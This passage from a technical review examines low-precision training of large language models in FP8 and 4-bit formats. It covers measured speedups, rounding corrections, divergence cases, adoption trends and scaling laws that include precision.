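A later test on Hopper chips suggests that the speed gain from FP8 can be very small for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, trained a 671-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V3's design on 256 chips. Each chip processed 1,122 tokens per second in BF16 and 1,157 in block-scaled FP8, a gain of 3%.

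With a 236-billion-parameter model, FP8 was 5% to 6% slower than BF16 at the same settings. But FP8 used less memory, so the chips could recompute fewer intermediate results during the backward pass, whereas BF16 ran out of memory when set to do the same. With that change, FP8 reached 1,831 tokens per second, close to BF16's best of 1,839.

Zhang and colleagues used FP8 as the baseline for their own 4-bit method, so they may not have tuned it fully. DeepSeek processed about 1,540 tokens per second per chip, a third more than Zhang and colleagues did, with a model of the same design in the same format. The two clusters differ, and with only 256 chips, Zhang and colleagues had less spare memory and had to recompute more. Still, the software and the cluster made a much bigger difference here than the number format did.

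A 3% gain in speed may also be too small to offset the effect of coarser rounding. In a separate test on a 16-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues measured a loss 0.29% higher in FP8 than in BF16 after 160 billion tokens. On Kaplan's curve, that increase is equivalent to losing about 6% of compute, twice the gain in speed.

Blackwell removes the detour to the general-purpose cores, but the software still has to create the 8-bit numbers and their factors. This is the 10% that Tao and colleagues measured on B300s. Their 21% is a better guide to current chips than the Hopper results, though it comes from a small model on four chips.

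### Results on dense models

Dense models use all their parameters for every token instead of sending tokens to experts. In *INFIR2*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained two dense models in FP8, starting from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued pretraining on another 160 billion tokens and then fine-tuned the models for reasoning.

Their recipe resembles DeepSeek's. Weights have one scaling factor per square block, activations have factors within each token, and all 8-bit numbers are in E4M3. The scaling factors are rounded up to powers of two. Master weights, weight gradients and the optimizer's averages stay in 32 bits.

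| Setting | Forward and backward time, BF16 → FP8 | Peak memory | Trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, texts of 32,000 tokens | 3,170 → 2,950 ms | 57.8 → 51.7 GB | 345 → 360 |
| 1.5B, texts of 8,000 tokens | 2,030 → 1,590 ms | 68.1 → 58.3 GB | 340 → 376 |
| 7B, each layer split over four chips | 9,590 → 8,360 ms | 78.1 → 67.4 GB | 409 → 461 |
| 7B, each layer split over two chips | 7,080 → 5,530 ms | 53.2 → 50.8 GB | 453 → 537 |

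The forward and backward passes took 7% to 22% less time, memory use fell by 5% to 14%, and throughput rose by 4% to 19%. If a whole job took 22% less time, its throughput would rise by 28%, which is more than the reported gains. The throughput figures therefore probably include work outside the two passes and are the safer guide to a complete run.

In three of the four settings, the forward pass was slower in FP8. In the last row it rose from 1,760 to 2,300 milliseconds, while the backward pass fell from 5,320 to 3,230. The forward pass may be slower because the software makes some of the backward pass's 8-bit copies during it. The gain was also much smaller with long texts, where attention takes a larger share of the time. If attention stays in 16 bits, as it does in most recipes, FP8 speeds up less of the work.

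Wang and colleagues found nearly identical loss curves in FP8 and BF16 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, the FP8 version did slightly better on two tests and worse on two others, with the largest difference on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (29.5% against 31.9%). This is good evidence for continuing to train a model in FP8, but weaker evidence for training one from scratch.

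The largest speedup by far is also the earliest, from *FP8-LM* (2023), in which Peng, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft trained a 175-billion-parameter model on H100s 75% faster than a widely used BF16 system, with 39% less memory. Even if 8-bit precision doubled the speed of matrix multiplication and conversions took no time, matrix multiplication would have had to take up 86% of the BF16 system's training time to explain the whole gain. But the team also used 8 bits for much of what other recipes keep in 16 or 32, including the gradients that chips exchange, which cut the traffic for weights by 63% to 65%.

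Peng and colleagues also stored the optimizer's numbers in fewer bits. For each parameter, a standard optimizer stores a master weight, a gradient, and running averages of the gradient and its square. At 32 bits each, these take 16 bytes. They reduced this to 6 bytes by using 8 bits for the gradient and its average, and 16 bits for the master weight and the average of the squares, whose values can be too small for FP8 to represent. For 175 billion parameters, this cuts the total from 2.8 trillion bytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s, to 1.05 trillion, which fits on 14.

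Later developers adopted only part of this approach. DeepSeek, Wang and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues went back to 32-bit master weights, giving up some of the possible savings to reduce the risk of a failed run.

### Outliers and unstable runs

Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024) argue in *To FP8 and Back Again* that FP8 training should be judged by whether it is profitable, since developers already know that it is possible. If FP8 makes each step 20% faster but the model needs 20% more steps to reach the same loss, training takes just as long. When a run diverges, the developer also loses the work done since the last saved copy and the time it takes to restart, and these losses can easily exceed what FP8 saves.

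Lee and colleagues tested Peng's software at its most conservative setting, on two models with about 120 million parameters each. A Llama-style model trained on a clean collection of educational web pages did equally well in FP8 and BF16. But a GPT-2 model trained on another collection of web text had a higher loss in FP8 than in BF16, and the gap did not close even with six times as many training steps. The gap became much larger when they also put the output layer in FP8. They suspect that data quality explains why the two models had different results, though the models also differ in design.

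Training in BF16 can also diverge. In the same study, 18 of 188 GPT-2 runs in BF16 diverged within the first 5% of training, while none of 70 did in TF32, which has three more mantissa bits. If TF32 had the same failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 70 runs would be about 1 in 1,000.

Some failures appear only late in training. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Fishman and colleagues (2024) in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama model began to diverge in FP8 after 200 billion tokens. The cause was outliers from SwiGLU, a step in many language models that multiplies two numbers calculated from the same input. If both numbers become ten times larger, their product becomes a hundred times larger. A single scaling factor per tensor handles such outliers badly, and Fishman and colleagues reduced the problem by adding more scaling factors.

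This weakens the evidence from shorter runs. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both compared FP8 with BF16 over 160 billion tokens, so neither test would have detected a failure that begins at 200 billion.

The best evidence on long runs comes from much longer ones with block scaling, which limits the damage from outliers. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 70 times as many as in Fishman's failed run, without ever having to go back to an earlier copy of the model. The 15-trillion-token MXFP8 run by Mishra and colleagues also stayed close to BF16. Lee and colleagues see DeepSeek's success as support for their argument, because DeepSeek had to write special kernels and use much finer scaling than earlier methods did. The block-scaled recipes have held up well, but Lee and colleagues seem to be right about the earlier methods, and developers who use one scaling factor per tensor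 still have reason to worry about long runs.

Small details of a training recipe can still make a large difference to the results. Tao and colleagues took a partly trained model with 167 billion parameters and continued training it in BF16 and in two versions of MXFP8 that differ only in how they round the scaling factors. After about 11 billion more tokens, the version that rounds up, as Mishra and colleagues recommend, had a loss 0.0005 above BF16. With the rounding from the first MX standard, the loss was 0.022 higher and the gradients were about 50% larger. Readers therefore can't infer much about accuracy from the fact that a model was trained in MXFP8 unless the developer also gives the rounding rule.

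### Which developers have adopted FP8

Public evidence of FP8 training comes mostly from developers that release their models' weights. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's software for training large models, lists DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2 and Ling-2.0 as models trained with block-scaled FP8. All three are Chinese, and the last two came out in 2025. The software's default 8-bit format on Blackwell chips is MXFP8.

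Epoch AI tried to measure the spread of formats more systematically in *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). It started with 837 notable models from 2008 to 2025 and had a language model search their technical reports and code for the training format. The search identified the format for 272 of them, about a third. A check against 194 hand-labelled entries found 8 errors, so the language model's mistakes are a smaller problem than the missing data for the other two-thirds.

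FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of models after about three years and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, Epoch AI expects it to become the standard by around 2028, possibly followed by 4-bit formats. Two earlier cycles are weak evidence for a forecast, and the date depends on the starting point. Five years from the introduction of the FP8 formats in 2022 is 2027, while five years from DeepSeek-V3 is the end of 2029.

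Secrecy could bias the count in either direction. Epoch AI notes that early adopters tend to be among the largest users of compute, and that many developers of recent high-profile models publish little about training, so the count may understate how common FP8 is. It could also overstate it, because developers have a reason to write about a new format but may not bother to mention BF16.

Releases since the study suggest that the largest open models are ahead of the projected schedule. Several were using FP8 by 2025, and Nvidia used its 4-bit NVFP4 recipe for all of the pretraining of a model released in 2026, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). These examples cast doubt on the idea that 4-bit training will wait until FP8 is standard, but they cannot confirm or refute the 2028 date because they do not show what share of all new models use FP8.

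## Training in 4-bit precision

Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic two to three times that in 8-bit, and 4-bit numbers take up about half the memory. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible bit patterns, so rounding errors are large. Developers have found corrections that make 4-bit pretraining work for large models, though the corrections use up part of the extra speed.

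The usual 4-bit format, E2M1, has 1 sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit. It can represent these values and their negatives:

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

Rounding to the nearest 4-bit value changes a number between 1 and 6 by up to 20%, compared with about 6% in E4M3. The narrow range is a bigger problem. The largest value is only 12 times the smallest nonzero one, while in E4M3 the ratio is about 230,000. If a whole tensor shares one scaling factor, every number below a 24th of the largest rounds to zero. In a tensor with one value of 100 and all the others between −4 and 4, everything except the 100 would round to zero, so every practical method of 4-bit training uses block scaling.

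### MXFP4 and NVFP4

MXFP4, the 4-bit member of the MX family, and NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, both store E2M1 numbers in blocks that share an 8-bit scaling factor. Nvidia's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares the two.

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Block factor | Power of two | E4M3 number |
| Second factor | None | One 32-bit number per tensor |
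| Storage per number | 4.25 bits | 4.5 bits |

An E4M3 factor can fit a block more closely than a power of two, but it has a much smaller range. NVFP4 therefore needs the second factor to bring all the block factors of a tensor within that range. The software calculates them as follows, where 6 and 448 are the largest values in E2M1 and E4M3:

tensor factor = 6 × 448 / largest magnitude in the tensor

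block factor = tensor factor × largest magnitude in the block / 6, rounded to E4M3

Suppose the largest number in a block is 3.4. Dividing the block by 3.4/6, or 0.567, would turn 3.4 into exactly 6. But MXFP4 has to round 0.567 up to a power of two, which is 1, so the numbers stay as they are and 3.4 rounds to 3. The block doesn't use the values 4 and 6.

In NVFP4, the tensor factor is 2,688/42, or 64. The block factor is 64 × 0.567, or 36.3, which E4M3 stores as 36. The software divides each number in the block by 36/64, or 0.5625. This turns 3.4 into 6.04, which rounds to 6. Multiplying the 6 by 0.5625 gives 3.375. The table shows what happens to five numbers in the block, assuming that 3.4 is also the largest number in MXFP4's longer block.

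| Original | After MXFP4 | After NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 3 | 3.375 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.281 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

This example is close to the worst case for MXFP4, which does much better when the largest number is just under 6. Still, NVFP4 also did better when Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in each format. The loss was about 2.5% above BF16 with MXFP4 and 1.5% above it with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

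MXFP4 has a speed advantage, however. Hu (2026) points out in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* that an MXFP4 scaling factor depends only on the 32 numbers in its block, so the chip can convert each block as soon as it is ready. With NVFP4, the chip must first find the largest number in the whole tensor.

### How the training recipe limits rounding errors

Block scaling alone is not enough. Nvidia's models diverged early in training when every linear layer (a multiplication by a weight matrix) used plain NVFP4, so Nvidia's recipe adds four corrections.

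**Random Hadamard transforms** spread outliers over their neighbours. A Hadamard transform replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of all of them. For four numbers a, b, c and d, the new numbers are

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b − c + d)/2

This turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which has no outlier to distort the scaling factor. If the software transforms both inputs of a matrix multiplication, the result stays the same apart from rounding. For example, multiplying 8, 0, 0, 0 by 5, 1, 1, 1 entry by entry and adding the products gives 40. The transform turns the second list into 4, 2, 2, 2, and the same calculation with the two transformed lists also gives 40.

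The transform can also create an outlier, because it turns 4, 4, 4, 4 back into 8, 0, 0, 0. The software therefore first flips the signs at randomly chosen positions, so that a pattern in the data is unlikely to line up with the transform. Nvidia applies the transform in groups of 16, and only in the multiplication that produces the weight gradients. Groups of 4 gave a higher loss, and groups of 128 were only slightly better than groups of 16.

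**Stochastic rounding** removes a systematic error from the gradients. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of rounding 3.2 when the nearest available values are 3 and 4. Ordinary rounding always gives 3, an error of −0.2, and such errors build up over many layers and training steps. Stochastic rounding gives 4 20% of the time and 3 the other 80%, so the average is 3.2. Individual errors can be larger, such as 0.8 when 3.2 becomes 4, but this is acceptable for gradients because their errors partly cancel over many steps. The method is unsuitable for weights and activations, and using it on either made a 1.2-billion-parameter test model diverge.

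**Two-dimensional scaling** gives each weight the same rounded value in the forward and backward passes. With ordinary blocks, as in MXFP8, the two passes use separately rounded copies of each weight matrix, so the same weight can have two different values, and the gradients are computed for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. Nvidia's recipe avoids this by using a single scale factor for each 16-by-16 tile of weights. Sharing one factor among 256 weights makes the rounding coarser, but training can adjust the weights to the values available. Activations and gradients still use blocks of 16.

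**Keeping selected layers in higher precision** prevents divergence. Rounding errors in the weight gradients tend to be largest in the last layers. For a 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept the first two and last eight of 62 blocks in BF16, which amounted to 16% of the linear layers. A later test suggested that keeping only the last four blocks in BF16 would have been enough to prevent divergence. Attention, the master weights and other parts that most FP8 recipes keep in 16 or 32 bits also stay in those formats in 4-bit training.

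These exceptions limit the speedup. If 16% of the multiplication stays in BF16 and the other 84% becomes four times faster, matrix multiplication as a whole becomes 2.7 times faster.

### Nvidia's test on 10 trillion tokens

Nvidia used this recipe to train the 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The model replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which need less computation on long texts. For the first 80% of training, the loss in NVFP4 was less than 1% above the loss in FP8. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% at the end, as the learning rate fell.

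Benchmark scores differed less clearly. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did better on average in mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and in multilingual tests (80.2% against 77.9%), but worse in coding (56.7% against 59.5%). Nvidia suspects that its lower coding score is due to noise in the tests. Each format had only one training run, so noise could equally explain the results that favour NVFP4.

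The 1.5% loss gap is harder to dismiss, because closing it would take about 35% more compute on the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. But developers can avoid most of that extra compute by switching back to higher precision near the end of training. When Nvidia moved only the forward pass to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, the gap shrank to 0.5%, even though only about 6% of all the computation was in BF16.

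Nvidia also tested the corrections by removing them one at a time. From a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens, it continued training without stochastic rounding, Hadamard transforms or the square tiles, and the loss was worse each time.

These results don't show whether NVFP4 speeds up training, because Nvidia only simulated the format in this study. It rounded numbers to NVFP4 values and then multiplied them in BF16, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025).

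### Which corrections matter most

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several recipes using the same software and type of chip. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion per token. The longest runs covered 1 trillion tokens. They started from Nvidia's 2025 recipe and made four changes in turn.

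1. They replaced the square tiles of weights with ordinary blocks of 16. For the backward pass, the software rounds the already rounded weights again, which keeps the two versions close.
2. They applied Hadamard transforms to both multiplications in the backward pass, in groups of 128 and with new random signs throughout training.
3. They replaced stochastic rounding of the gradients with MS-EDEN, a method from *Quartet II* (2026). It randomly rotates the numbers and then corrects each block's scaling factor, which removes the bias with smaller errors than stochastic rounding. For the other inputs to the backward pass, they added Four Over Six, which chooses between two possible scaling factors for each block.
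4. They used Four Over Six in the forward pass as well.

Each change lowered the loss of the mixture-of-experts model, and the third one helped most. After 1 trillion tokens, the loss was just under 0.81% higher than with BF16, an improvement of 0.36 percentage points on Nvidia's recipe. For the dense model, the remaining gap was just under 1.2%, an improvement of 0.24 points. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by no more than 0.06% in training loss, so these improvements are real, but they had little effect on benchmark scores. Of twelve comparisons between the old recipe and the new one, only two showed a difference larger than the variation between repeated runs, both in favour of the new recipe.

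Even the improved recipe needed some layers in BF16, because the dense model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer was in NVFP4. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. This makes results from shorter runs hard to trust. For example, *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes block factors with a wider range. Hu describes the method as using 4 bits in every eligible internal layer, without Hadamard transforms, but the test ended after 189 billion tokens, well before the point where Agrusa and colleagues' model diverged.

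In a longer run, described in *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) successfully trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without keeping the first or last layers in higher precision. Their model normalizes its numbers at many more points than a standard transformer does, which may protect it from outliers. So whether a model needs BF16 layers probably depends on its design, and developers can't assume that a standard transformer can do without them.

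### Peak speed and measured speed

Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic units are as fast as Nvidia's specifications suggest. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 7,700 trillion FLOP/s on a B200 in 4 bits, 3,850 trillion in FP8 and 1,930 trillion in BF16. The speed differences between formats are much smaller for complete training steps.

NVIDIA tested training speed on B200 chips with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and measured 1,165 trillion FLOP/s per chip in BF16, about 1,540 trillion in 8-bit formats and 1,850 trillion in NVFP4. Going from 16 to 8 bits made training about 1.3 times faster, and going from 8 to 4 bits added another 20%. Training reached 52% of the chip's peak speed in BF16 but only 21% of its 4-bit peak in NVFP4. Part of the 4-bit gain came from using less memory, which let each chip process twice as many texts at once.

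The speedup is larger for larger models, because matrix multiplication takes up more of their training time. NVIDIA also compared NVFP4 with FP8 on two Blackwell systems, the GB200 and the newer GB300. For Llama 3 8B, NVFP4 was 1.31 to 1.35 times as fast as FP8. For a model with 405 billion parameters, it was 1.44 times as fast on the GB200 and 1.73 times as fast on the GB300. The published launch script for these tests turns off the Hadamard transform, so the full recipe may be somewhat slower. *Quartet II* reports speedups over BF16 that rise from 1.48 times for a model with 3.3 billion parameters to 1.68 times for one with 11 billion.

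Fishman and colleagues got a speedup of only about 20% over BF16 in their long training run. In reinforcement learning, *miniTE* (2026) found that training updates were 4% to 6% slower with a plain version of NVFP4 than with BF16. Using 4 bits in the forward pass and BF16 in the backward pass made the updates 1.33 to 1.39 times as fast as with BF16 alone, but the gain was much smaller with an MXFP8 backward pass. Converting numbers to a shorter format can evidently take more time than the faster multiplication saves.

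Hu tried to reduce this overhead with kernels that, in one operation, calculate scaling factors, round the numbers and arrange them for both passes. His tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Blackwell chips, with training runs of up to 160 billion tokens. The last column of the table shows each speedup divided by the extra compute needed, according to Kaplan's curve, to offset the higher loss.

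| Recipe | Tokens per second per chip | Speed relative to BF16 | Loss above BF16 | Speed after allowing for loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | – | 1 |
| NVFP4, Nvidia's software | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% | 1.12 |
| The same, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.21 |
| MXFP4, Hu's kernels | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.30 |

Better kernels affected speed more here than the choice of 4-bit format. Keeping four blocks in BF16 reduced speed by 2% but improved the net result. The last column probably overstates the gains from the 4-bit recipes. Kaplan's curve implies that making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 22% more compute, while in Nvidia's comparison of MXFP4 with NVFP4, making up one percentage point took 36% more tokens. If that ratio held for Hu's MXFP4 recipe, nearly all of its gain would disappear. Switching to BF16 near the end of training could recover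 some of the loss, but Hu's figures do not include such a switch.

### The largest models pretrained in 4 bits

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that Nvidia pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in the 4-bit format NVFP4. The model has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them per token. Its last 16 layers and several other parts, including the attention projections, stayed in higher precision. Nvidia knew of no larger successful case of pretraining in NVFP4.

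This run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. But Meta used almost six times as much, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and training compute for frontier models has grown quickly since then. So Nemotron 3 Ultra used far less training compute than frontier models, though its parameter count is comparable.

The loss diverged twice during the run. Nvidia traced the first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, to a separate change that had reduced the precision of the output layer's gradient sums from 32 bits to BF16. Reversing that change fixed the problem. Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching the whole model to BF16 did not help, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause, though trillions of tokens of 4-bit training could already have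 left the model unstable. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate sooner and ended pretraining at 20 trillion tokens.

To estimate how much NVFP4 reduced accuracy, Nvidia took copies of the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The loss in NVFP4 averaged less than 0.4% above that of the copies. Nvidia treats this as a substitute for a full BF16 run, which would have been very expensive, but 74 billion tokens may be too few to undo all the effects of earlier rounding. The result still fits a trend in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, where the gap to BF16 fell from just under 1% for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token to under 0.6% for one that uses 8 billion. If the gap keeps shrinking with size, 4-bit training will suit the largest models best, since they also gain the most speed.

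Rounding had a subtler effect on the smaller *Nemotron 3 Super*, which has 120 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end of pretraining, 7% of its weight gradients were exactly zero. In a test with a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens. Switching a copy of Super to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens lowered the loss but didn't lastingly improve benchmark results, so Nvidia kept NVFP4 to the end.

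Other developers have published less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces MXFP4 after pretraining, to prepare the model to run with 4-bit weights. In this later training, the software rounds the expert weights to 4 bits but converts them to FP8 before multiplying, so the arithmetic still runs at 8-bit speed. The developers of the leading closed models disclose too little about their training to show whether any of them pretrains in 4 bits.

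## How much accuracy lower precision costs and where the gains end

The basic scaling law predicts loss from model size and training data alone, so it gives the same loss for a model trained in 4 bits as for one trained in 16. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) proposed the first scaling law that also includes precision. They treat rounding as if it removed parameters, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained in a lower-precision format might do only as well as a 16-bit model with 800 million. This lets researchers compare accuracy and speed by measuring both in compute.

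### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Kumar's team kept the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues but replaced the number of parameters N with an effective number:

N_eff = N × (1 − exp(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − exp(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − exp(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w and P_a are the numbers of bits used for weights and activations, and P_kv is the number used for the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. The three γ constants measure how sensitive each part is to rounding. Each factor approaches 1 as the number of bits grows, so each extra bit matters less than the one before, until adding more makes almost no difference.

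Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small models to fit the constants, with 30 to 220 million parameters, 1.5 to 26 billion training tokens and precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They rounded only in the forward pass, and to integers, which are evenly spaced. They simulated the rounding, so the experiments measured accuracy but not speed.

Their fitted constants, which include a small offset in each exponent, show that lower precision hurts activations most. At 8 bits, the factors are 0.93 for weights, 0.89 for activations and almost 1 for keys and values, which together reduce the model's effective parameter count to 83% of the actual count. At 4 bits, the factors are 0.70, 0.33 and 0.83, and the effective count falls to 19%. Activations do worst partly because each activation tensor had a single scaling factor, which a few outliers can distort.

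To find the best precision, Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of training is proportional to the number of bits:

C = (6/16) × N × D × P

If halving the bits halves the compute needed, the best precision is the one that keeps the most effective parameters per bit, which turned out to be 7 to 8 bits. This optimum doesn't depend on the compute budget, because a given precision keeps the same fraction of effective parameters in small and large models. To check this, the team trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters in floating-point formats from 4 to 32 bits, all with the same compute budget, and again found the lowest loss near 7 to 8 bits.

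The experiments give stronger evidence that a penalty exists than that it follows this particular formula. On held-out runs, the formula explained 82% of the variation in loss. A version in which rounding reduces both effective parameters and effective data explained 84%, but Kumar and colleagues preferred the simpler formula.

### Turning the penalty into a compute multiplier

Suppose a format makes training r times faster and keeps a fraction e of the effective parameters. A model with N parameters trained in that format reaches the same loss as a BF16 model with eN parameters trained on the same D tokens. The BF16 model would need 6eND FLOP. The low-precision run performs 6ND FLOP but r times faster, so it takes as long as 6ND/r FLOP in BF16. The ratio is

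compute multiplier = 6eND / (6ND/r) = r × e

A format that trains 1.5 times faster and keeps 90% of the parameters has a multiplier of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. It breaks even when the fraction of parameters it keeps equals 1 divided by the speedup, which here is 67%.

This calculation assumes that both runs use the same D tokens and that the developer makes up for rounding with a larger model. Making up for it with more data can take far more compute. With Kumar's constants and 18 tokens per parameter, replacing a lost 10% of parameters takes about 12% more tokens. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, it takes 2.7 times as many, because a small model already trained on so much text gains little from more. The format that was 1.5 times faster would then take 1.8 times as long to reach the same loss. This is also why the best precision rises with the amount of data when the model size is fixed, as Kumar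 and colleagues found.

The formula also assumes that rounding reduces only the effective number of parameters. *Quartet* (2025), which presents a method for training in 4 bits in both the forward and backward passes, uses a scaling law in which rounding in the backward pass also reduces the effective amount of training data. If the effective data is a fraction d of the actual data, the multiplier becomes r × e × d. With d at 0.9, the multiplier falls from 1.35 to about 1.2.

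### How better rounding moved the answer to 4 bits

*QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed the training method and lost much less accuracy with the same number of bits. It applies a Hadamard transform to weights and activations, which spreads out the outliers, and then chooses the scaling factor that gives the smallest average error for bell-shaped data. In the backward pass, it ignores the gradients of the values that rounding changed most, which are the least reliable.

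They trained Llama-style models with 30 to 800 million parameters and fitted one value of e for each precision. The table compares these values with those from Kumar's formula. It also shows each value multiplied by the ideal speedup, which is 16 divided by the number of bits.

| Bits | Ideal r | e, Kumar and colleagues | r × e | e, Panferov and colleagues | r × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
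| 8 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 5.3 | – | – | 0.43 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 8 | – | – | 0.16 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 16 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.32 |

At 4 bits, the newer method keeps more than three times as high a fraction of the parameters. Kumar's team also rounded the keys and values, but this explains little of the difference, because their figure at 4 bits would still be only 0.23 without that rounding. So 7 to 8 bits was the best precision for a particular way of rounding, and better rounding lowered the optimum.

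However, the 4-bit optimum applies to the cost of running a model. Panferov and colleagues kept the backward pass, which accounts for two-thirds of the training arithmetic, in 16 bits. Even if the forward pass became four times faster, training would be only 1.33 times faster overall. Multiplying that by 0.70 gives 0.93, so the method as tested would be a small net loss for training.

### Floating-point formats and the limit on data

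Training mostly uses floating-point formats, and in these a single number of bits is too crude a measure. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by a team from Tencent and several universities, found that Kumar's formula fitted such formats poorly when they were very short. The team trained 366 models and added a separate penalty to the basic law:

penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log2(B) / (γ × (E + 0.5)^δ × (M + 0.5)^ν)

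E and M are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, B is the number of values that share a scaling factor, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. Reducing the block size from 128 to 16 lowers log2(B) from 7 to 4, which cuts the penalty by 43%. The best splits between exponent and mantissa were E2M1 for 4 bits and E4M3 for 8, the formats chip makers had already chosen.

The unusual term, D^β, makes the penalty grow with the amount of training data. The team reasons that a model trained on more text packs more information into each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it. Since the ordinary benefit of extra data keeps shrinking, more tokens make the model worse past a critical data size. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the team estimates this size at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in 4 bits. Only the 4-bit limit matters in practice, since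 developers have trained small models on 2,000 tokens per parameter, which would be 2 trillion tokens here, or five times that limit.

Longer 4-bit runs have not shown this reversal. If the exponents α and β are about equal, the critical data size grows with the square root of model size and would be about 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 12 billion parameters. Nvidia trained a model of that size in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens, and its results came close to those of FP8. The training method used small blocks and other corrections, so the critical data size probably depends heavily on the method, as the best precision does.

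The team also rounded only one of the two inputs to each matrix multiplication, choosing the inputs whose rounding did the least harm. A chip generally needs both inputs in a short format to run at full speed, so the fitted penalty is probably too low for real training. But this law has been checked on much larger models than the other laws have, and it predicted the losses of models with 1.2, 7 and 70 billion parameters that were not used in the fit. Under this law, the best precision rises slowly with compute but stays between 4 and 8 bits for any budget from 10^21 to 10^31 FLOP.

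Integer formats seem to reduce a model's effective number of parameters, while floating-point formats seem to add a separate error. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives both patterns in a simple linear model. Integer rounding errors are about the same size for large and small values. If the step is 0.1, then 5.03 becomes 5.0, which hardly matters, but 0.03 becomes 0. This noise hides the weakest patterns in the data, which are roughly the ones that additional parameters would capture, so the model behaves like a smaller one. Floating-point errors shrink with the value, so they don't hide the weak patterns. In this analysis, both kinds of rounding also add an error of their own and reduce the effective amount of data.

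Floating point is not always better, however. In experiments by Panferov and colleagues, 4-bit integers did slightly better than 4-bit floating-point numbers. They suggest this is probably because evenly spaced values more closely fit the bell-shaped data their method produces.

### Whether the penalty fades in larger models

If rounding has the same effect as removing a fixed fraction of the parameters, it increases loss by less as the model grows. With Kumar's constants, making the model four times as large roughly halves the increase. But *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the error from rounding remains, however large the model or long the training.

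In one example, a single weight has a best value of 0.25, but the format can store only whole numbers. The software keeps an exact master copy of the weight but calculates the gradient from the rounded value.

1. While the rounded weight is 0, each step pushes the master copy up a little.
2. When the master copy reaches 0.5, the rounded weight jumps to 1.
3. At 1 the gradient is three times as strong in the opposite direction, so a single step undoes the last three.

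The rounded weight therefore repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 forever. The average loss is 3/16, compared with 1/16 for a weight that stayed at 0. Smaller steps and longer training do not end the cycle.

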